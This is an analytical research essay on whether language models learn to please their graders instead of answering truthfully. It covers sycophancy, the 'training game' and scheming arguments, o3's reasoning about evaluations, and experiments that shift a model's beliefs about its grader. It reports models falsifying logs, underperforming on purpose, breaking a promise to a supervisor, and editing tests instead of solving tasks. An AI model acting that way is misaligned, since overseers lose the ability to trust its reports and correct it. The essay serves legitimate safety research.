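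A weak preference can still be easy for a model to learn. In about 59% of the roughly 10,900 HH-RLHF pairs without a tie, people preferred the more agreeable reply. Expecting this split instead of an even one improves a learner's predictions by only about 0.02 bits per pair, but this adds up to about 240 bits over all those pairs. A model that could recognize valid claims might attribute much of the pattern to people preferring correct replies, while one that couldn't might learn that agreement itself is good, a risk Bhattacharjee and colleagues also mention.

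Replacing the human raters with an AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In another of their experiments, the researchers trained a small language model with an AI judge. Scoring instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. The researchers had picked those values as likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

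Training on human feedback can also make wrong answers harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the two tasks tested, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. The rate of acceptance rose by 24.1% on question answering and by 18.3% on programming.

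This is clear evidence that training can select for approval at the expense of accuracy. It is weaker evidence for human simulation, because the graders might not have given those wrong answers themselves. For example, a grader might approve a convincing but faulty program that they would not have written. The result also doesn't show that the models withheld better answers, since they may only have learned a more persuasive style. How a model could come to fit its graders this way without knowing about its training is a separate question.

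### Could training select an honest expert?

Human text also contains careful scientists, good teachers and people who correct their friends. Training on human judgments might therefore make the model speak as one of them rather than as an average person. In the example with 2,000 labels, suppose a typical forum member would get 200 wrong, including the 20 that the graders got wrong. Compared with an honest expert who makes none of these errors, the forum member fits the graders' labels better by 85 bits on those 20 but worse by about 765 bits on the other 180, so the expert fits better overall by about 680 bits.

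This is a good answer to the fear that training on human labels must produce the average opinion of the internet. But a character with exactly the graders' misconceptions would still fit the labels 85 bits better than the expert. Careful grading selects a careful character, and where the graders share a misconception, the labels favour a character who shares it. If developers could find and remove those 20 labels, the expert and the simulated grader would fit equally well, and the choice between them would depend on the prior.

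Marks and colleagues describe post-training in similar terms. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and the language model becomes more like that character in general. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. By the same logic, a model trained on a few wrong labels for health questions might become more likely to repeat other myths that the same people believe, even on questions that no grader had answered.

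The context of an example can change what the model learns from it. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of following instructions. Similarly, if the prompt attributes a label to a fallible rater, the label might be weaker evidence about what the assistant believes. This could help explain why describing the evaluator reduced agreement with wrong sums in the experiment by Harris and colleagues.

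Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to reuse the characters a model learned in pretraining. Characters are a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour, and nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which a helpful person could plausibly have given the assistant's replies. They also expect training to adapt existing mechanisms before building new ones, as evolution adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers.

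The strictest version of this idea treats further training only as new evidence about who is speaking, which would make the Bayesian example almost literally true. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments suggests why. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the assistant gets a harmless dice problem (heads) or a request to help poison a city's water (tails), then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from just before the result. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, while its base model usually divided the probability about equally in such tests. The assistant's preferences had affected a coin toss in someone else's message, which shouldn't happen if training had only changed the model's estimate of the assistant's character.

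They also expect that much longer reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the text, which could be good or bad for honesty. A model trained on program outputs or proofs might learn to report answers that no person knows, because the grader checks the result directly instead of relying on anyone's opinion. The same amount of training on human approval might teach it to persuade people in ways that no human writer has tried.

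### Changing the characters on offer

Developers can also change the prior by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the text about AI in their training data. They then presented each model with thousands of situations involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks, and asked whether an AI assistant would take a safe action or a misaligned one. They had written documents about AI facing situations like those in the main questions, but had written none for a separate set of questions based on textbooks.

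| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and its effect carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a smaller effect, which didn't carry over.

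All four models then went through the same post-training, but a large difference from pretraining remained. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI also made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to represent bad behaviour clearly may make that behaviour easier for later training to suppress. So the characters in the pretraining text affect the assistant, but they don't always make it more like them.

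The effect can also wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a pretrained model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The models of Tice and colleagues may have kept more of the effect because they were trained on about a thousand times as much added text, most of it during the original pretraining.

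Both studies measured values and conduct but didn't test whether a model would tell its graders something they didn't believe. An assistant can choose the safe action in every scenario and still repeat a mistake that its graders, its developers and the people who wrote its training text all share.

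## Can a model fit its graders without knowing it is being trained?

People use "grader modelling" to mean three things, only one of which requires situational awareness. Suppose a model's graders like confident answers and believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model might learn to sound confident about everything because confident answers scored well. This habit involves no representation of people, so it isn't strictly grader modelling, but the two can look the same in the model's behavior.

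Alternatively, the model might use a representation of a generic human reader to work out what an ordinary person would think of each answer. It would then repeat the myth about knuckles because an ordinary person would agree with it. Or it might work out who is about to score its answer, which requires a representation of the grader in the current episode. It would then repeat the myth to lay raters but not to a panel of doctors.

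| | What the model works out | What would change its answer | What it must know about its own situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded habit | Nothing about people | More training | Nothing |
| Generic reader | What a typical person would think of this answer | A different question, or a different audience in the text | Nothing |
| Grader of the current episode | Who or what will score this answer, and what they reward | New evidence about the scoring | That its own answer will get a score |

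### Fitting a grader by accident

The clearest case is a simulated robot, because it could not have known anything about its graders. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, in which a person watches pairs of short video clips of an agent and picks the clip that comes closer to the goal. About 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used non-expert raters and needed feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

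A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The agent had started by acting at random and had not been trained on any text about people or cameras. Presumably some of its early movements happened to put the hand there, and the raters, who couldn't judge depth from the video, preferred those clips. Training then made the movement more common. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

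The result is much like the photograph taped over the SmartVault's camera, except that nobody planned it. The system's reward model was a model of the grader, since it predicted how much a person would approve of the agent's behaviour. But it was part of the training procedure, and the agent itself only had to learn the movements.

Such knowledge is harder to rule out in a language model, whose training text describes people and perhaps AI training. But it could hardly have mattered in best-of-n, one of the methods Gao and colleagues (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models (the proxies) on its judgments, and then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score. In best-of-n, the language model generates n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores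 highest. The language model doesn't change, and it gets no information about which answers they keep.

Even so, the selected answers fit the proxy too closely. As the selection became stricter, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. The values of α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 raises it by 1. Choosing the best of 10,000 raises it by only 0.81. A larger selection contains more good answers, but it also contains more answers that the proxy badly overrates, and beyond some point these win.

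The two scores diverged in a similar way when Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also about the same for larger language models as for smaller ones. If knowledge about the grader caused the gap, we might expect it to be bigger for larger models, since they know more. This is only weak evidence, because models in 2022 knew less about their own training than current ones might. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

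So selection by a grader is enough to produce behaviour that exploits the grader's mistakes. This could also explain why the models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied became more convincing when they were wrong. A persuasive style raised the ratings, and training would have strengthened it whether or not the models had any information about the raters. These experiments mean that a good fit is not evidence of awareness, though they don't show that today's models fit their graders only in this way.

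### A reader learned from text and labels

Unlike a fixed habit, a representation of a reader lets a model adapt its answers to each question. The model can predict that people will reject one false claim and accept another, even if no grader has ever scored either. The SmartVault's human simulator does this without needing any information about whether its answers are being checked.

The reader needn't be an average person, either. In the example with 20 wrong labels, the simulator did better by predicting the mistakes of those particular graders. With enough labels, a model could learn that its graders distrust statistics or dislike jokes without learning what a grader is, so a detailed picture of the graders is not a sign of situational awareness.

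Labels from past episodes adjust the model's weights, which then stay the same until new labels change them. If the developers replaced their lay raters with doctors, a model that had learned about its graders only from labels would keep repeating the knuckle myth for a while. A model that represents the grader of the current episode could drop the myth as soon as it saw evidence of the change, before a doctor had scored anything. To do so, it would have to recognize that the evidence applied to the answer it was writing, which is the self-locating knowledge that Brad Pitt lacks when he reads about his own illness.

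Prompts that describe an evaluator, like those in the experiment by Harris and colleagues, are a borderline case. The model can treat the evaluator as a character, like the examiner in a story about an exam, and write what would please that character. It needs situational awareness to fit its real grader only when the prompt leaves that grader out or describes the wrong one.

### How much a base model knows about itself

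If base models already knew that they were AI systems in training, the distinction would have little practical use. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) looks for the origin of chatbots' statements about themselves by counting phrases in four text collections related to two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The Pile, Pythia's pretraining text, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Dolma, which is close to OLMo 2's pretraining text, includes them. The other two collections are from OLMo 2's post-training; one contains example dialogues and the other contains pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

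| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

These rates come from collections of very different sizes. Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so a rate of 0.28 per billion still means roughly 730 occurrences of "as an AI language model". The example dialogues have only about 0.65 billion tokens, so their much higher rate comes to about 1,700. A model trained on all of Dolma is therefore exposed to the phrase, but in text where "I" almost always refers to a person.

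The models' behaviour fits the counts. Šekrst had them continue prompts about inner life, such as "Are you conscious?" Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from a small Pythia model described an AI in the first person, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The model usually continued as a human speaker, for example someone discussing meditation. OLMo 2's base model mentioned AIs in the third person in 29% of its continuations. Of the continuations it wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, where it could write the chatbot's lines without treating itself as the chatbot.

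Training on the example dialogues quickly raised the share of continuations with a first-person reference to being an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%. But when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the share in the finished model fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. The finished model also described a human life in 24 of 25 diary entries that it wrote "as itself". The model's claim to be an AI seems to depend more on the assistant's role in a dialogue than on any stable knowledge in the network.

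The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger base models trained on recent text may be better at recognizing their own situation. The study was also about statements on consciousness, and a model could say "I am an AI" without knowing anything about its graders. The study is good evidence that chatbots learn how to talk about themselves in post-training, but weaker evidence about what large base models know.

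Even fully trained assistants are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. It measured how often each model showed a given behaviour under different conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. Each model was then asked to predict its own rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted rates rose and fell exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 would mean no relationship.

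When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the correlation was 0.28, which is not significantly different from 0.24. Other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

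Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own behaviour. One consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that, when it had only a description to go on, its estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than its estimates for AI agents in general. This would be expected if training had rewarded modest, reassuring answers, which a model can give without self-knowledge.

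However, a model doesn't need much insight into its own tendencies to fit a grader. A job applicant with little self-knowledge can still guess what the interviewer wants to hear. The model needs information about graders, and some indication that one of them will score this answer. A general picture of how developers test AI assistants could supply most of the information about graders. Post-training makes the model write as an assistant, which could provide much of the indication that its answer will be scored.

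### Awareness as inference about where the text came from

So far, recognizing a grader has looked like an extra ability on top of predicting people. There is a strong argument that it is the same ability. A language model receives only text, and to continue it well the model has to infer what produced it. In pretraining this mostly meant inferring the author, but the rule works for any source:

P(source | text) ∝ P(source) × P(text | source).

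A prompt might come from a doctor, a forum member, a programmer with a broken program, or a researcher running a benchmark. Suppose that one prompt in ten comes from a test, and that the model is given a prompt with features, such as tidy wording and a single checkable answer, that are 20 times as common in tests as elsewhere. The odds that this prompt comes from a test rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. This is the same calculation that identified the doctor in the health thread from one technical term, except that the possible sources now include somebody testing a model.

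The two kinds of reader then merge as well. If g stands for a possible judge of the reply, the approval the model should expect is

P(approval | text, reply) = Σ_g P(g | text) × P(approval | text, reply, g).

When the text contains few clues about the grader, P(g | text) is spread over many kinds of people, and the model in effect has a generic reader. The model does the same thing as the clues increase, but the probability concentrates until nearly all of it is on one grader.

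This argument also implies that measurements of a model's awareness of being tested depend partly on how artificial the tests are. Whether a prompt is a test depends on what the sender plans to do with the answer, and the text may contain no trace of that. Researchers can replay real users' conversations as a test, and no model could then tell the test from ordinary use. If all evaluators switched to this method, models would appear much less aware of being tested, although the models themselves would be the same.

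Graded training tasks are easier to recognize because the people who set them have no reason to disguise them, and want the model to understand the task and have some idea of what counts as success. Such tasks also existed long before language models. Human text is full of exams, job interviews and competitions, and describes how people behave in them, including how they guess what the examiner wants. A model could learn from this text what a graded situation looks like and how to do well in one, without reading anything about AI.

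The argument causes problems for some of the concepts researchers use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative. But a prompt rarely makes clear what the scenario includes. One person who asks for a program may want the model to think about the tests the program must pass, while another may send the same prompt and regard such thinking as an attempt to game the tests. To tell which person sent the prompt, the model has to think about the sender, who is also outside the scenario.

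The concept still works in clear cases. If a user asks for a summary of a report and the model starts to reason about a hidden monitor that nobody has mentioned, it has plainly gone beyond the task. Developers could also make unclear cases less common by stating in the prompt whether the model should consider how they will grade its answer. But the objection is right that there is no sharp line between interpreting a request and being aware of a grader.

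### What is left of the distinction

One answer is that awareness is only a matter of degree, and measurements of models partly support this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested OLMo 3 at several stages of training, using as a probe the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The paper reports that this probe could already separate benchmark questions from real conversations in the base models, and did so considerably better after training on example dialogues. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness also increases with model size in four model families.

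The base models' distinction may not have been about graders. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in topic, style and length, and a model that has read many of both could tell them apart the way it tells recipes from news reports. Matching the wording of the 16 pairs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the test still used the two kinds of text.

Base models also almost never mention being tested. The judge in the same study found any sign of such a remark in less than 1% of their answers, compared with 3% to 4% after training on example dialogues. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) similarly reports a rate of about 1% during pretraining. The rate rose with training on example dialogues, fell sharply with training on preference pairs, and rose again with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. About three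 more weeks of that reinforcement learning, on the same data, roughly doubled it. These swings probably reflect what each stage rewards models for saying, as well as what they can infer.

Pretraining gives a model much more reason to conclude "this is an exam" than "somebody will mark what I write next." A base model that recognizes an exam could reasonably continue with a weak student's wrong answer, an answer key or the next question. During pretraining, the model's predictions never affect the text that follows, which always comes from the document. In reinforcement learning, the model continues its own earlier words, and its score depends on them.

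This difference may be smaller than it seems once post-training has given the model a fixed role. A model that always writes the assistant's lines, and infers that somebody is grading the assistant, has all the information it needs to adjust those lines. It could do this without a concept of itself, just as an author can make a character behave well in front of a judge. For predicting a model's behavior, self-locating knowledge might amount to little more than this connection between the assistant in the text and the model's output.

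The most important difference is that pretraining rewards a model for inferring the source of a text because this helps it predict the next words, while training on scores rewards the same inference only when it leads to answers the grader likes. The two can require opposite behaviour, for example when the most probable next line in an exam is a common mistake that the grader would mark down. So pretraining can teach a model to recognize a grader, but the tendency to use this to please the grader needs another source, such as reward or the imitation of characters who do it.

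A model can also have the information without using it. In the OLMo study and its companion tests on other models, the probe's reading for a prompt barely correlated with whether the model remarked on being tested (correlations were below 0.19). But pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made several of the models mention tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. In those cases, the inference that it was being tested affected what the model did, but this doesn't settle whether models pursue approval flexibly or only out of habit.

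If a model learns to make the inference in pretraining and learns to use it mainly in later training, deleting documents about AI from the pretraining text would remove less than it appears to. The text would still describe thousands of exams and the people who took them, and a grader's rewards could teach the model to apply what it had learned from those descriptions.

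## Does situational awareness add pressure of its own?

A model can learn to give answers that match its graders' mistakes without knowing that it is being graded, either through a rewarded habit or through a learned representation of human readers. Situational awareness might still make the match closer or change what the model is trying to achieve. The cleanest test would compare two models with the same pretraining and the same grades, only one of which could recognize that it had a grader. Such a pair is hard to build, so the case for an extra pressure rests on arguments about what an aware model would do and on experiments that track or change what a model believes about its grader.

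### Playing the training game

The best-known argument that situational awareness adds its own pressure is in Cotra's 2022 essay, the source of the example about the Church's examiners. Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. To do well, Alex has to learn how the world works, including how people think and how the company trains its models. The graders sometimes make mistakes, and when they do, an honest answer scores lower than the answer that looks best. So Alex scores highest by using this knowledge to work out what the graders will reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

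Developers can respond by checking answers more carefully and penalizing any deception they find. But this also rewards a model for deceiving only where nobody will find out. Suppose the graders misjudge 100 of 10,000 training episodes, giving 0 to the honest answer and 1 to a pleasing falsehood. In the other 9,900, the honest answer is also the pleasing one and scores 1. The developers then recheck 60 of the 100 and correct the scores.

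| Policy | Score before the corrections | Score after the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the honest answer | 9,900 | 9,960 |
| Always gives the pleasing answer | 10,000 | 9,940 |
| Predicts which answers the developers will recheck | 9,940 | 10,000 |

With the corrections, honesty scores higher than always pleasing people, but a model that can predict which answers will be checked scores higher than either. That advantage would disappear if the developers chose the 60 at random. An honest answer to any of the 100 would then earn 0.6 on average and a pleasing falsehood 0.4, so even a model that knew all about the procedure would do best by being honest.

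Carlsmith's 2023 report considers why a model would play this game. The model might value the score itself. Or it might have a longer-term aim and score well to protect that aim, because it expects the developers to modify it if it scores badly. Carlsmith called the second case scheming and estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce it in models advanced enough to scheme. Scheming requires situational awareness, an aim that extends beyond the current training episode, and a belief that high scores now will serve that aim later.

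One argument Carlsmith examines rests on how many goals would lead a model to score well in training. Without situational awareness, a model needs a goal close to the intended one to score well. Once it understands its training, almost any long-term goal gives it the same reason to score well, and there are many more such goals than intended ones. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doesn't treat it as proof, because training doesn't pick at random among goals that score equally well. A schemer, which seeks a high score to serve some other goal, also has to use computation to work out why and how to please the grader, which a model whose goal is the task itself doesn't need to do.

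### What knowledge of the grader could add

A human simulator works out what a person would think, but many graders are now programs or other AIs. Suppose a program checks a sorting function on three lists. A function that only stores the three correct outputs would pass, although any programmer who read it would reject it. To find that exploit deliberately, a model has to reason about the checking program. Bronson Schoen, who studies scheming at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that the "grader" in models' reasoning about coding tasks doesn't seem to be a human authority, and that models search for a literal grader. This doesn't look like a simulation of human opinion, though human text does describe many programmers who wrote code just to satisfy a test.

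An aware model could also adjust faster when the grader changes, as when doctors replace lay raters. In the example with 20 wrong labels, the simulator had an advantage of 85 bits. A model that learned about its graders only from labels would need about 20 labels that contradict the old errors to cancel that advantage. Only one question in a hundred touched on those misconceptions, so the model would need about 2,000 new labels in total.

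A situationally aware model could behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention a setting with strict limits on data retention, where a model may conclude that its developers are less likely to log and later review its actions.

Situational awareness can also give a model a motive to use what it knows about its grader, but in Carlsmith's account, only if the model already has an aim to protect. A model that wanted to help its users could know everything about its grader and use none of it. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a model that reasons about oversight may still ignore the grader's preferences or even act against them.

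### Selection could do the same work

A sceptic can reply that the term "awareness" only describes what selection has produced. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever led to them. If a model talks about its grader more as its scores improve, the talk may be a side effect of that selection.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this idea precise with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, training multiplies the probability of each output by a weight w, where the weights average 1. If s measures some trait of an output, its average changes from E[s] to E[ws], so

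change in the average of s = E[ws] − E[w]E[s] = Cov(w, s).

The trait becomes more common whenever it correlates with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward. In the paper's test, a toy policy chose from a fixed set of actions, and reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Traits became more common if they happened to accompany high reward and less common if they accompanied low reward.

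Training can make a model mention its grader more often even if the mentions don't improve its answers. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 10% of its answers, and 60% of those answers are right, compared with 50% of the others, perhaps because the mentions occur in its more careful answers. If each round of training weights each kind of answer by how often it is right, the share that mention the grader rises to 11.8% after one round and about 81% after twenty.

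*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict, before training, when reward hacking will take over, without considering what the model knows. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The data came from 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. The paper's simulator describes a model only by how often it produces a correct solution, a hack or something else on each problem, and by how each batch of results changes those rates. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted when hacks would make up half the attempts of a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same training recipe.

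The hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of how soon hacking would take over. A model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one that hacked less. Hacking also developed very differently in the same starting model depending on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a better order, which let them train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. So even for this simple behaviour, a model's initial tendencies don't determine what training will select.

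These results fit the sceptic's view but don't establish it. Drivers have destinations, even though one can forecast traffic from past counts of cars without knowing them. The models were also small and needed to learn only a particular trick.

Selection can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and situational awareness could make the model more likely to try an exploit. Suppose a model would stumble on an exploit once in a million attempts, and training allows 100,000 attempts. There is only about a 10% chance that it ever finds the exploit. If thinking about how the grader works leads it to try the exploit once in a thousand attempts, it will do so about 100 times, and selection can then make the exploit common.

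### Reasoning about grading in o3

The most detailed record of such reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested o3 during part of the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, such as whether it would falsify records, the rate at which o3 said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no tasks of that kind. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming, the broader category that includes such statements, increased on both kinds of test.

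Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often, so its behavior changed as well as its wording.

The stakes also affected how much the model reasoned about the evaluation. In one version of a test, the model learned that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score *below* the threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this reasoning were a reflex triggered by test-like wording, it should have increased in both versions, because their wording was nearly the same.

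The effect on the model's behavior is less clear. In one test, it privately answered a survey about its attitudes and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. It reasoned more and more about oversight and considered a wider range of guesses about what would earn reward, but it behaved badly about as often at the end as at the start. Its reasoning also confused training with evaluation. A model can apparently think a great deal about its grader without knowing whether it is being trained or evaluated. A wrong guess about what earns reward also may not improve its score.

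Later training had very uneven effects. The table compares the end of this stage with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the drop on the log test meant that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Researchers have to change a model's beliefs about the grader to find out whether its behaviour depends on them.

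### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test is to put a claim about the grader in the prompt. In one example, a user asks for an odd number while a stray note indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and a copy of o3 saved late in training answers 4. But a capable model may see the note as a trap and do what it thinks the real evaluators want. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 recognized a similar conflict as a test and sided with the user.

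They therefore use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of memos, articles and papers that a language model has written as if some claim were true. The claim might be that OpenAI's automatic grader gives Python code a higher score if it builds lists with comprehensions, a compact notation, instead of loops. The documents never describe an AI acting on this preference, so the model can't learn to do so by imitation.

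If a model learns only that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

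The contrastive version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and that another authority, D, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy's code has the feature, then

grader gap = R(grader wants f, D wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, D wants f).

Each authority gets about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both authorities, 1 for one that always follows the grader, and −1 for one that always follows D. Since a rate close to 0 or 1 has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap after replacing each R with its log-odds, log[R / (1 − R)].

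To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always matched the authority the copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which may mean its training hadn't worked very well. Final rates differed by at most 4 percentage points across five runs of one setting, each with a slightly different sample of documents.

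They then tested four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. The beliefs concerned three matters of coding style, and the authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions for each matter took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps among those three, such as between users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

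This last comparison is an important control, because all the gaps should have grown if later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents or readier to obey any authority. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

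The same method can test honesty. In one task, a supervisor grants the model the access it needs only if it promises never to use an editing tool, but the model can't finish the job without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
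|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 on the early checkpoint to 4.2 on the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so even then it may have been acting on the assumption that finishing was what counted. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the gap was also small on the early checkpoint and large on the late one.

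Training that rewards hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. After this training, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open model from a different developer. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi developed a weaker tendency to hack.

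These experiments are much better evidence than a model's remarks about tests, because they change what a model believes and measure what it does. A fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, since the documents wouldn't have changed it. A generic picture of human readers can't easily explain why a model would follow the grader's preference over the users'. But the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and they may not hold for other models.

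One attempt to reproduce these results has already failed. In December 2026, the blogger vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* had found that more of this training made a model in the same family remark on tests more often, so a model may make more of these remarks without becoming more inclined to follow the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

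### What the starting gaps can show

None of the models in these experiments was a base model, so any of the earlier training stages could have produced the gaps. Before the hacking training, gpt-oss-120b was already a finished chat model that had been through reinforcement learning and safety training, so its 33-point gap at that stage can't be treated as a measure of the pretraining prior. The early o3 checkpoint was also already in reinforcement learning.

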